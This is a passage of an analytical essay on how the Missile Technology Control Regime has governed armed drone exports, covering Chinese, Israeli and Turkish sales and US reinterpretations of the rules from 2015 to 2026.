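China also agreed to set up a factory in Saudi Arabia to build as many as 300 drones, and offered factories to Pakistan and Myanmar. The RAND study warned that such factories could speed up the spread of large drones if their owners began exporting. The MTCR banned its members from exporting Category I factories, but China was not a member, and the CH-4s that the Saudi factory was to build had a declared payload too small for Category I.

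Israel had dominated the market long before China entered it. The Stimson Center counted 30 countries that had bought Israeli drones and cited an industry estimate of $4.62 billion in exports between 2005 and 2012. Most of the exported drones were unarmed. Palestinians began reporting strikes by Israeli drones in 2004, though Israeli officials did not admit to any until 2022. By 2017 Israel had reportedly approved armed drones for Germany and India but had not delivered them.

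Israel was outside the MTCR but had promised to follow its guidelines, and it seems to have done so more faithfully than China. According to the Center for Public Integrity's account of the RAND study, export control rules blocked both Israeli and American sales to Jordan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. With two of the three main suppliers unavailable, these countries turned to China.

Turkey's position is different because it joined the MTCR in 1997, although press accounts often describe it as a non-member. Its best-known armed drone is the Bayraktar TB2. The Turkish army received the first six in March 2016 and was using them against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, by September. The manufacturer, Baykar, lists the TB2's payload as 150 kg. Its maximum take-off weight is 700 kg including the airframe, so it can't carry close to the MTCR's 500 kg payload threshold. Turkey can therefore export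 it case by case without breaking any MTCR rule.

Turkish exports grew quickly after the best-known American refusals. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which covers 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023, found that Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021. China, Turkey and the United States had together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent (five or six sales). Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that got their first armed drones from Turkey between January 2021 and November 2026.

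### Drones just under the line

When governments negotiated the MTCR, no drone other than a cruise missile reached the Category I threshold. According to the Stimson Center, manufacturers soon built drones up to that threshold and then exceeded it with the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. In the late 2000s, the members considered exceptions for some drones above the threshold but decided against them. An exporter could avoid the presumption of denial by keeping a drone's declared payload below 500 kg.

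| Drone | Made in | Payload | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | I |
| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | II, as declared |
| Heron TP, export version | Israel | 450 kg | II, as declared |
| CH-4B | China | 345 kg | II, as declared |
| Predator | United States | 200 kg | II |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | II |

The Heron TP shows most clearly how a company can fit a product to the rule. Israel's own version is a Category I drone, while the manufacturer lists the export version's payload as 450 kg. India signed a contract for ten armed Heron TPs in 2015. Horowitz points out that nobody can verify what governments say about a drone's payload. American chip designers later fitted their products to the AI chip thresholds in much the same way.

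The Wing Loong II is the most doubtful entry in the table. RUSI gives it a loaded weight of 4,200 kg and an endurance of up to 32 hours. Its payload is only 20 kg below the threshold, and a drone that can fly for 32 hours must carry far more than 20 kg of fuel that it doesn't need for a 300 km trip. If the airframe can bear the extra payload, the MTCR's rule on trading range for payload would put the drone in Category I. China was not a member, so it did not have to defend its figures to anyone.

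General Atomics built the Predator XP, which is often mentioned alongside these drones, without the ability to carry weapons because Washington was reluctant to export armed drones of any size. The MTCR categories don't depend on whether a drone can carry weapons, and the company did not need to reduce the payload because the original Predator's was already far below 500 kg. In Jordan's case, even the unarmed version did not satisfy the US government.

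### How far armed drones spread

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence. It tracks which countries were pursuing or had obtained armed drones each year from 1994 to 2019, and tests whether the type of government, the desire for status and security threats such as terrorism helped to explain the pattern. Status-seeking states were more likely to pursue armed drones. The type of government made no significant difference before 2011, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them.

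They attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made armed drones easier to obtain, mainly for non-democracies. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, and 11 of these bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones. Majalla's article, which presents the same research, reports that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period. ThePrint reports that non-democracies were more than four times as likely to pursue armed drones. Together, the two figures suggest that non-democracies tried more often and also succeeded more often.

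A new seller would explain both when the change happened and why it was so lopsided. But by around 2011, governments had also watched a decade of American strikes, and the technology had become easier to build. The study examines what happened once China was selling, so it leaves open why China started and whether American restraint contributed to that decision.

The RAND study of large drones, armed or not, found ten countries operating Category I drones and more than 15 operating "near-Category I" drones just below the limits, according to C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales*. It attributed the faster spread mainly to China, Israel and the UAE, all outside the MTCR. RAND's analysts were less worried about drones carrying weapons of mass destruction than about enemies using drones to watch American forces before a war.

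Sales data suggest that armed drones were rarely traded until the mid-2010s. CNAS found that only 11 of the 439 drones transferred between countries from 2010 to 2014 were armed. By 2017 China was exporting twice as many military drones as the United States, according to SIPRI figures cited by The Washington Times. SIPRI's data are less reliable for the value of American exports. The Stimson Center notes that they show at least $3 billion in authorised exports over the two decades to 2014, while industry experts estimated $2 billion to $3 billion for 2005 to 2012 alone.

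Owning armed drones did not always change how a country fought. RUSI's *Armed Drones in the Middle East* drew on interviews in 2018 with officials, company representatives and air force experts about seven countries in the region. It found that armed drones had visibly changed the use of airpower only in Iran, Turkey and the UAE. Iran and Turkey had built their own, while the UAE was one of four importers. The other three, Jordan, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, went on using airpower much as before. A count of countries with armed drones therefore overstates how far useful military capability had spread.

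The count has continued to rise. Drone Wars UK's November 2026 list has more than fifty countries, including Togo, Kosovo and the Maldives.

### Did the refusals create the competitors?

Many American critics of the policy think it gave rise to foreign competitors. The 2024 CNAS dataset's introduction blames American adherence to the MTCR for competition from China and Turkey. The Mitchell Institute (2020), an aerospace think tank that wants looser export rules, quotes the Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping as saying that American restrictions were "precisely what gives China a great opportunity". These claims could mean that refusals sent customers to existing Chinese companies. They could also mean that China and Turkey would not otherwise have built an armed drone industry, which is a much stronger claim with much weaker evidence.

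Some customers almost certainly switched from seeking American drones to buying Chinese ones. Jordan asked for an American drone, was refused, and had Chinese ones within about two years. The UAE wanted armed drones from the United States and bought them from China instead. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iraq, whose histories are less well documented, bring the total to five of China's ten early customers. The usual accounts of American refusals don't include the other five, and the United States would have been very unlikely to sell armed drones to Myanmar or Turkmenistan even without the MTCR.

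For the countries that switched suppliers, the MTCR was only part of the obstacle. It did not require the United States to refuse Jordan the Predator XP. It also does not distinguish armed from unarmed drones, so it cannot explain why Washington sold the UAE a Predator that could not carry weapons but refused one that could. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after relaxing its interpretation of the MTCR in 2020.

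At least six of China's original ten customers, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Pakistan, have since bought Turkish drones. This is evidence against the claim, which could be made in defence of the critics' view, that the market was lost by 2020. Linden Blue, the chief executive of General Atomics, warned in 2017 that American restrictions were helping competitors to build a customer base for at least twenty years, but he had an obvious interest in saying so.

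Horowitz listed the United States, China, Iran, Israel, Russia and Turkey as the countries that had built their own armed drones by 2017. The United States would not have sold Reapers to China, Iran or Russia under any export rule, so its refusals of other buyers can't explain why those three developed drones. In *China's Drone Diplomacy*, Fiala traces China's success partly to a domestic defence strategy that emphasised unmanned systems and helped state-owned companies find a niche in the arms market. Sales to the Middle East probably gave those companies money and experience, but the CNAS dataset shows Chinese drone sales peaking in 2014, two years before Jordan had its CH-4s.

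Israel was reportedly using armed drones by 2004, years before the disputes over Jordan and the UAE. Turkey is the most plausible case of a refusal producing a competitor, because it also asked the United States for armed drones in these years and did not get them. But Turkey had already begun developing its own Anka drone in 2004, so the refusals did not start the effort. They may have led Turkey to invest more and move faster, as Levine and Smith's model of arms production would predict.

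The controls prevented some transfers and delayed others by years. Italy waited four years for approval. Jordan and the UAE received no Reapers in this period and got worse drones instead. The American refusal weakened Jordan, an American partner, by delaying its purchase roughly two years and leaving it with drones of much lower quality.

The small number of countries with large drones is a better argument for the MTCR. Thirty-one years after the agreement began, only ten countries operated Category I drones, and many of those were American allies. Even China, which had not joined, saw value in declaring payloads below 500 kg. A CH-4B with 345 kg of small missiles is dangerous, but it can't deliver a simple nuclear warhead. In *Preserve Past Achievements!*, Schörnig (2017) argued for keeping drones in the MTCR until governments had a broader agreement to replace it, to preserve the restraint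 that members had already accepted.

The rule was not the only reason Category I drones were rare. Large drones are expensive and need satellite links, trained crews and analysts. Many buyers only wanted to fire small missiles at insurgents, which a TB2 can do. Drones like the Wing Loong II also count as Category II largely because their makers say so. If they belong in Category I, more than ten countries had Category I drones in 2018.

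## 2015 to 2020: failed amendments and the first reinterpretation

The Obama administration responded to the growing trade in armed drones by putting conditions on buyers. On 17 February 2015 it announced an export policy specifically for drones. The policy is classified, but the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) gives a public summary. The policy kept the strong presumption of denial for Category I drones. The government could require sensitive drones to be sold through Foreign Military Sales, a programme in which the buyer deals with the US government instead of the manufacturer. It could also monitor how buyers used the drones.

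Every buyer of an American military drone also had to accept four principles. It agreed to follow international law, to use armed drones only with a lawful basis for using force, not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or force against its own population, and, where appropriate, to train its operators to reduce the risk of unintended harm.

### The joint declaration of 2016

The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt similar standards. On 5 October 2016, it and 44 other countries published a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. Jensen (2016) reports in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* that 48 countries had signed by late October. The total later reached 53. The signatories affirmed that the law of armed conflict and human rights law apply to armed drones. They also agreed that exports should follow existing arms control norms and that governments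 should report these exports "where appropriate".

Britain, Germany and Australia signed the declaration. France, Israel, Brazil, Russia and China did not, according to VOA's *US, 40 Other Countries Set Rules for Armed Drones*. The United States was therefore the only one of the three main suppliers of military drones at the time to accept it. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who supported the effort, thought the standards were too weak to ensure responsible sales. A commentary in Lawfare predicted that the declaration would have little effect on the spread of armed drones and might hinder American exports. Both criticisms could be right, because a weak standard can still burden the one large exporter that follows it.

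Talks on more detailed standards were to begin in early 2017. Rights and Security International's *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* describes a US-led group of states drafting them. In July 2020, almost four years after the declaration, American officials were still negotiating the text.

### What the Trump administration changed in 2018

In April 2018 the Trump administration replaced the 2015 policy with another classified one. *New Policies Promote Arms, Drone Exports* (Abramson, 2018) notes that its five main objectives included more trade for American companies. Stohl, writing for the Stimson Center, identified three practical changes. Manufacturers could negotiate drone sales directly with foreign governments. Enhanced monitoring after delivery became optional. The government also stopped giving special scrutiny to laser designators, which mark targets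 for guided weapons. The 2015 policy had applied the same export criteria to unarmed drones with laser designators as to armed drones.

In the State Department's *Briefing on Updated Conventional Arms Transfer Policy and Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2018), Peter Navarro, President Trump's trade adviser, blamed the previous administration's restrictions for Chinese sales. He said China was competing in international markets that would be worth more than $50 billion a year within a decade. If he meant drones alone, that figure was probably a large overestimate. A 2015 forecast by the consultancy Teal Group, which Jensen cites, put the drone market, civilian and military, at $14 billion in 2025. When a reporter asked how many jobs the policy would create, Navarro said any figure would be speculation.

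Another reporter asked whether the presumption of denial had changed. Tina Kaidanow, a senior State Department official, replied that it was "not a feature of a particular administration" but came from the MTCR itself. She said the reason for it, to keep delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction from spreading, still applied. The United States would loosen its own rules and ask the other MTCR members to change the rest. Two years later it decided it could change how it applied the presumption without the other members' agreement.

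### The speed proposals

More than a decade earlier, the members had already rejected an American proposal to take certain drones out of Category I. The new attempt began with a discussion paper at the members' plenary meeting in Dublin in October 2017. The paper proposed adding a speed threshold to those for range and payload, so that a drone would belong to Category I only if it met all three. After meeting British officials, the campaign group Drone Wars (2017) reported that the speed was "yet to be agreed" and that the technical talks might take several years.

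The formal proposal followed at a meeting of technical experts in March 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, it included a method for determining a drone's maximum speed and a definition of "cruise missile", neither of which was in the MTCR annex. Governments keep MTCR proposals confidential, so the sequence of figures comes partly from press reports and later American statements.

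| Date | Speed below which a Category I drone would get Category II treatment | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2017 | 650 km/h, as reported | Discussion paper |
| March 2018 | 800 km/h | Formal proposal |
| By July 2020 | 700 km/h, with stealth drones excluded | Revised proposal |
| July 2020 | 800 km/h | US policy, without agreement |

The first figure comes from Defense News' *Here's how the Trump administration could make it easier to sell military*, which cited sources familiar with the talks. The Mitchell Institute reports that the members rejected 800 km/h as too high at their next plenary, in Auckland in October 2019. In June 2020, the institute expected the United States to propose 600 km/h.

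The exact speed limit mattered less for the best-known American drones than the long argument over it suggests. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, so any of these limits would have released it from Category I. The Global Hawk, with a top speed of about 630 km/h, would have stayed in Category I under a 600 km/h limit but left it under a 650 km/h one. Defense News adds that a 650 km/h limit would also have released pilotless versions of the fast helicopters that American companies were developing. Experimental jets such as the X-47B, which cruises near the speed of sound, would have stayed in Category I under all of these limits.

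### Why speed?

Range and payload can't separate a large drone from a cruise missile, because both can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The State Department wanted a measurable way to loosen controls on surveillance drones without also loosening them on missiles. Ford, who was responsible for nonproliferation as an assistant secretary of state, wrote that every known cruise missile flew faster than 800 km/h, while most drones used for surveillance or border security flew slower. Speed is also harder to change after a sale than payload, since a buyer can replace fuel with a warhead but can't make a propeller-driven Reaper fly at 800 km/h.

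The Mitchell Institute objected that a drone's indicated airspeed varies with altitude and atmospheric conditions. The American proposal dealt with most of this problem by using true speed in still air, calculated for a standard atmosphere. It took each drone's maximum speed from the limits engineers already set when certifying an aircraft as safe to fly.

Speed is less closely tied to the danger that the MTCR's founders had in mind. A slow drone is easier to shoot down, which makes it a worse way to deliver a nuclear weapon, but it can still deliver one to a poorly defended city. The change did not affect how far a Reaper could carry a simple nuclear warhead. The Congressional Research Service considers the speed test's effect on proliferation unclear, though it cites RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 that played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles.

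### Why the members did not agree

By Ford's count, officials discussed the American proposal at five meetings of technical experts, two policy meetings and two plenaries without reaching the required consensus. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, Ford (2020) accused at least one member of "reflexive opposition to anything the United States proposes". He almost certainly meant Russia, though he did not name it. Horowitz had told Defense News in 2017 that Russia might block a change for geopolitical reasons, and that the United States could then apply the speed limit on its own.

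A Russian veto alone would have stopped the amendment, but other members had doubts too. If the Mitchell Institute is right about Auckland, the objection there concerned the figure itself. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies explicitly asked the United States not to reinterpret the agreement by itself, and Stohl told Shephard that their opposition was "great and widespread". An ally could have supported the amendment and still opposed a unilateral step, so these requests don't show how many governments would have voted for 700 km/h. Ford said that many members supported the proposal. Because members don't publish their positions, outsiders can't tell whether Russia was the only country blocking it.

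### The decision of 24 July 2020

On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the United States would "invoke our national discretion" to treat Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II. The MTCR's text did not change and still puts these drones in Category I.

The American licence requirement did not change either. An exporter of such a drone still needs a licence for every destination except Canada, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *UAV Policy Update*. Officials now judge the application case by case, as they do for Category II drones. Ford stressed that this did not create a presumption of approval.

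The government kept several limits:

- Cruise missiles, hypersonic aircraft and advanced unmanned combat aircraft stay under the presumption of denial, as does a slow drone if the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.
- A buyer must get American consent before arming an unarmed drone.
- The United States continues to notify other members before it exports a Category I drone.

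Ford also promised that the United States would keep refusing to export factories for Category I drones and the technology to develop or produce complete ones. This promise is hard to reconcile with the regulation for dual-use drones that took effect in January 2021. That regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021), extends the exemption from the policy of denial to controlled items for the "design, development, production, or use" of the slower drones. The Bureau expected only twenty more licence applications a year, because few American commercial drones were that large. The change therefore mattered mostly for military sales, which the State Department reviews.

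Ford said the United States had offered the other members 700 km/h to leave a wider gap between drones and cruise missiles. He argued that the national policy didn't need this gap because it did not apply to cruise missiles, but the American proposal of March 2018 had excluded them too. The wider gap may have been more useful in an agreement that 35 governments would each interpret for themselves. A simpler explanation is that the United States no longer had to bargain with anyone.

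### Can a government rebut a presumption in advance?

The government's legal argument is based on the wording of the guidelines, which ban outright only the export of factories and set a "strong presumption" of denial for the drones themselves. Ford reasoned that good enough grounds can overcome a presumption, since otherwise it would be an ordinary rule. He compared it to the presumption of innocence, which prosecutors overcome whenever they prove someone guilty. Since the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government, he concluded that the government may state in advance some of the cases in which the presumption is overcome, and that the export of slow drones is one of them.

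Ford was right that the guidelines had never banned these exports, as American sales of Reapers to allies showed. But his comparison with criminal law weakens the rest of his argument. A prosecutor overcomes the presumption of innocence with evidence against a particular defendant. If a court announced that the presumption no longer protected people accused of minor crimes, it would be abolishing the presumption for them. The 2020 policy similarly removed the presumption of denial for a whole class of drones before anyone had applied to buy one, and Ford himself described the change as "exempting them from the strong presumption of denial".

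Under the guidelines, Category I exports are also supposed to be rare, whereas the American policy lets the government routinely approve sales of slow drones as long as each sale passes the ordinary review. And the United States had spent more than two years seeking an amendment with much the same effect, which suggests that it had regarded the text as an obstacle. Ford answered that an amendment would have been better because every member would then have applied the same speed limit.

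The MTCR has no court or other body that could rule on whether a reinterpretation is valid. In practice, it is valid if the government that makes it says so, and other members can only protest or change their own policies.

### The case for the change

Ford made his argument most fully in a February 2019 speech at the Hudson Institute, *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ford, 2019). He began by noting that governments wrote the MTCR's technical thresholds before text messaging existed. Drones had since acquired many uses unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, he said, but the thresholds still treated the larger ones as missiles. Members therefore held back from a growing market, while suppliers outside the MTCR sold there freely. Ford argued that because drones were spreading anyway, the members' restraint no longer prevented proliferation and only passed customers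 to suppliers that cared less about proliferation. If responsible countries won some of these customers back, they could at least attach conditions to the sales.

He also thought the rule endangered the whole MTCR. An agreement that could not adapt would face growing pressure until it broke, so relaxing the weakest part would protect the controls on missiles.

Horowitz had made a similar case in 2017 but wanted to go further and exempt drones, as the MTCR did crewed aircraft. Because the MTCR linked drones to missiles, he worried that if one member sold surveillance drones to allies under an exception, another could cite those sales to justify exporting ballistic missiles. He also worried that if the MTCR visibly failed to stop drones, it would lose its reputation for stopping anything. He added that disputes over drones distracted members from other problems, such as what to do about allies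 that wanted medium-range missiles. His exemption would have separated drones from missiles, and he suggested that members or a larger group could negotiate a new agreement for drone exports. He told Defense News that a speed limit was a "good practical solution" because it would free drones while keeping strict rules on faster missiles.

Industry's main concern was lost revenue. A former head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command argued in Defense One's *The White House Is Relaxing Drone Exports. Here's a Good Next Step* that export limits left companies with less money for research, so the United States would eventually lose its technological lead. He proposed the 800 km/h threshold that the government later adopted.

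The Mitchell Institute emphasised military cooperation. An American drone operator told the institute about taking over the pursuit of a truck from an ally whose drone was incompatible with the Reaper. The crews had to pass coordinates by telephone, and the Americans couldn't find the truck in city traffic. In another handover, where the ally's drone was compatible, the transfer took a double click. The argument about cooperation is stronger than the one about revenue, because it would hold even if the market for large drones were small.

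Neither the Mitchell Institute nor the Hudson Institute thought a speed limit would solve the problem. The Mitchell Institute wanted Congress to define drones as aircraft, which would put them outside the MTCR guidelines. It pointed out that 13 countries had the F-35 fighter, even though its stealth materials and other technology would face MTCR restrictions in a drone. But its main example of harm was the refusal to sell Jordan the Predator XP, which was already below the Category I threshold and so was unaffected by the 2020 change.

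### The case against

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball 2020) that critics were mainly concerned that other countries that make missiles or drones might follow the American example and sidestep the guidelines. The reasoning would be easy to copy. Russia, for instance, could announce that exports of conventional ballistic missiles to a friendly government also overcome the presumption of denial, and cite the same words about each government's own judgement. In *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball 2020), written before the announcement, he reported critics' warning that creating loopholes to gain market share would make it harder to hold other suppliers to the rules.

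Critics also disputed the expected benefits. Stohl said the change would not open markets that China and Israel already dominated, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones to which the Category I restrictions did not apply. The sales record supports her claim about what buyers wanted. Ford's claim that drones were spreading anyway was true of these smaller models but much less true of Category I drones, which were still rare, perhaps partly because of the members' restraint.

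Some of the objections were about human rights more than missiles. Senator Bob Menendez warned that the policy would send deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. Kimball named Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen, as possible beneficiaries. The MTCR's presumption of denial had kept some of these governments from buying large American drones, although the guidelines were never meant to address how a government fights its wars.

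The most far-reaching warning came two years before the decision, from an official who had worked on the MTCR for some 22 years. Van Diepen (2018), in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, observed that other Category I systems besides drones had a growing role in conventional war. China had deployed large numbers of ballistic and cruise missiles for tasks that other countries gave to manned aircraft, Iran was following, and American allies might soon want such missiles too. If members relaxed the rules for drones because drones served ordinary military purposes and posed little nuclear risk, governments could use the same argument for conventionally armed missiles. Any change for drones would therefore "have implications, if not set precedents" for missiles. Karako (2025), in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, later openly advocated relaxing controls on both.

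Van Diepen called the need for a change in 2018 "debatable" and defended the consensus rule. He said the rule was frustrating but forced members to consider a change thoroughly and reduced the risk of unintended consequences.

Van Diepen and Horowitz both worried that loosening controls on drones would lead to looser controls on missiles, but they drew opposite conclusions. The risk depends on the reason a government gives for the change. If the reason is that drones are aircraft because they come home and fly again, it doesn't apply to a missile, which flies once. But a government that cites drones' important conventional uses and the fact that outsiders sell them anyway could quite easily say the same of missiles. Horowitz relied mainly on the likeness to aircraft, while Ford relied mainly on conventional and civilian uses and on competition from outsiders. Van Diepen's objection therefore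 applied more strongly to Ford's version, even though the speed limit excluded missiles.

### A veto over the text but not over practice

Any of the other 34 members could block a U.S. proposal to change the MTCR's text, but the United States could change its own licensing policy without their consent. The veto was worth little in this case because the United States accounted for almost all of the members' exports of Category I drones, so its licensing policy was effectively the members' practice. The Congressional Research Service names no other member as an exporter of these drones.

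The members who resisted the amendment may have ended up with a looser rule. The proposed compromise had a limit of 700 km/h and excluded stealth drones. The American policy set the limit at 800 km/h and had no separate exclusion for stealth, although it kept the presumption of denial for advanced combat drones. But the American change applied to one exporter instead of 35. This was a poor trade for a government worried about American drones, but a reasonable one for a government worried about what the other members might sell.

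Ford and a White House official had warned at the February 2019 event that American patience had limits. Such a threat should encourage reluctant governments to accept a compromise while they can still influence it. But it does not sway a government that mainly wants to frustrate the United States, as Ford thought at least one did, because that government loses little if the Americans act alone and take the criticism.

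Members can also apply the rules more strictly on their own, as the United States did with Jordan, but they then lose orders to competitors, and loosening alone can win orders. Unilateral changes are therefore more likely to weaken a shared control than to strengthen it, at least when sellers compete for the same buyers and the controls exist mainly to prevent a danger they all face.

The White House invited the other members to adopt the 800 km/h standard. If enough of them did, the group's practice would change without an amendment. But members could choose a different speed or extend the exception beyond drones. The failed amendment would have set a common limit, and a country that wanted to exceed it would have needed a new excuse. After July 2020 the text still contained the presumption of denial, but any member that wanted to set it aside for a class of exports could cite an American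 precedent.

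## 2021 to 2026: drones treated as aircraft

The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but American officials still rarely approved exports of armed drones. Karako, who wants much looser controls, partly blames the State Department's nonproliferation offices. They wrote the detailed guidance for the new policy, and he says their process added delays and conditions. He says the policy did help with systems such as blimps, high-altitude balloons and pilotless helicopters.

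In March 2025, nearly five years after the change, the State Department approved the sale to Qatar of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the MQ-9 Reaper. Breaking Defense reported that this would be the aircraft's first sale to the Middle East. The official notice, in DSCA's *Major Arms Sales*, estimates the cost at $1.96 billion, or about $245 million per aircraft, but that total also covers hundreds of bombs, scores of missiles, radars and satellite ground stations.

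The MQ-9B is slow enough for the 2020 policy to cover it, so the MTCR's presumption of denial would not have stopped Washington from approving such a sale years earlier. Washington had other reasons to hesitate. According to the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, officials feared that adversaries would gain access to the Reaper's technology. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, cites a Reuters report that the same fear kept large American drones from Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the United States had been treating slow drones as Category II for a year and a half, yet Karako blames MTCR restrictions for the fact that Ukraine was then flying Turkish drones rather than American ones.

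### The guidance of January 2025

On 3 January 2025, seventeen days before he left office, President Biden signed a memorandum on how the United States applies the MTCR. The White House announced it on 7 January but published only a summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Under the memorandum, officials should review some Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems" more flexibly. Unlike the 2020 policy, it covers missiles and space rockets as well as drones.

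The memorandum replaced a 1993 policy that was stricter than the MTCR guidelines. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* explains that the United States had refused all Category I exports to countries outside the MTCR and had declined to encourage new missile and space rocket programmes even in member countries. In practice it helped only the programmes it had supported before 1987, mainly the French and British strategic missiles and the rockets of Japan and the European Space Agency. The new guidance allows the United States to help selected members develop missiles and drones, and to support the space rockets of selected countries inside or outside the MTCR.

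Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, argue that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial that neither its friends nor its rivals copied. South Korea, for example, came to rely on Russian suppliers for space technology. In Breaking Defense's *New Biden MTCR policy will free long-range missile tech, space launcher sales* (2025), a former official noted that the United States refused to sell Britain and Australia liquid-fuelled rocket stages even while helping them with nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS defence pact. Some of the restrictions the memorandum removed were therefore ones the United States had added on its own. Members had never agreed to block one another's space programmes, and the guidelines expressly say that they are not meant to impede space programmes unless those programmes could contribute to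 delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction.

The memorandum kept two limits. The United States would generally still not support the development or acquisition of Category I military missiles by countries outside the MTCR, and it would not transfer complete production facilities. Van Diepen reads the second limit as reaffirming the MTCR's ban on exporting factories. The White House summary's wording is slightly narrower. It excludes only facilities with everything needed to produce a Category I system independently, so a plant that made only some of the parts might be acceptable. A National Security Council spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the policy would help "boost our friends' production of advanced missiles", and Wilson and Swope expect it to lead to more licensed and joint production. Without the full text, outsiders can't tell how far such help may go.

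They also can't tell which countries qualify. The summary mentions AUKUS, which suggests Britain and Australia. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, first revealed the change in a speech in New Delhi. Daryl Kimball worried that announcing it there would make it harder to dissuade Pakistan, India's rival, from building long-range missiles.

Henry Sokolski, who ran nonproliferation policy at the Pentagon under President George H. W. Bush, accepted that a government might choose to share missile technology with its friends but objected to presenting this as nonproliferation. Van Diepen argued that American help would create foreign competitors for American companies. He also argued that the United States would find it harder to object when other governments used their own discretion to supply countries hostile to it, especially if they described the exports as parts for space rockets.

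### The decision of September 2025

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had approved the change, and the department had told key congressional committees about it on 3 September. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials now consider each sale under the general American policy on conventional arms transfers, weighing nonproliferation among other factors.

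The department's stated reasons were mostly commercial and military. It wanted to process foreign requests faster, open new markets and make deliveries more predictable. It also told Congress that allies and adversaries were increasingly using drones on the battlefield. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China. The department said the MTCR remained important and that it would not let its arms sales contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

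The change affects some aircraft much more than others. In the table, the light drone is a civil quadcopter that can fly for an hour. The jet drone flies at 900 km/h, and both it and the cruise missile can carry 500 kg well over 300 km.

| Aircraft | 1987 text | 2020 rule | 2025 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light drone | Not on the list | No change | No change |
| MQ-9 | Presumption of denial | Case by case, as Category II | Case by case, as a fighter |
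| Fast jet drone | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Case by case, as a fighter |
| Cruise missile | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The jet drone is the only one of the four that the 2025 rule released from the presumption of denial. In the Reuters report *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, Stone and Catchpole (2025) name General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril as companies that stand to benefit. Kratos and Anduril are developing jet-powered combat drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. For the MQ-9, the presumption had already ended in 2020, so the new rule mainly changed the procedure. That change could still matter a good deal to a buyer if Karako is right about the delays.

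The 2025 rule also has a different justification. Ford's 2020 argument left large drones in Category I, but in 2025 the government in effect reclassified drones as aircraft. Karako thinks this question of classification is older than the MTCR. In the 1970s, American officials began to ask whether missiles belonged with the nuclear weapons they might carry or with conventional arms such as fighters, and decided to group missiles with nuclear weapons. Karako welcomes the change for drones. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a recorded discussion, he points out that fighter sales also come with conditions on human rights and technology protection. But the MTCR guidelines exempt only manned aircraft, so they don't support treating drones as aircraft.

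The new boundary is harder to check than the old one. An engineer can establish whether a drone flies faster than 800 km/h, but under the 2025 rule officials must decide whether something is a drone or a missile. The MTCR's list doesn't help them, because it treats cruise missiles as one kind of unmanned aircraft. A reusable Reaper is easy to tell from a Tomahawk cruise missile, but a cheap drone built to crash into its target is harder to classify. A government that wanted to export long-range missiles could add wings to them and label them as drones.

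### The Saudi order

Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025, and Reuters reported that the September decision would allow the sale. The drones could be part of a $142 billion arms deal that the American and Saudi governments announced in May. That month, a General Atomics spokesman told Breaking Defense that the package "could include as many as 200" of the company's aircraft and would create an estimated 46,000 American jobs. By November, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*, the company and Saudi Arabia were discussing up to 130 MQ-9Bs and up to 200 Gambits, drones designed to accompany fighters.

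An order for 130 MQ-9Bs would exceed the 103 large drones that the United States had approved for all countries combined, according to RAND's 2018 count.

More than a year after the September decision, however, the State Department had apparently still not announced approval of the Saudi drones. It did approve a $24 billion sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia in September 2026, which Altman (2026), in *F-35 Sale To Saudi Arabia Approved By State Department*, expects to have major consequences across the Middle East. The drone talks may simply be slow, since the two governments have to settle price, numbers and equipment. But the delay suggests the MTCR was not the main obstacle, or at least not the only one.

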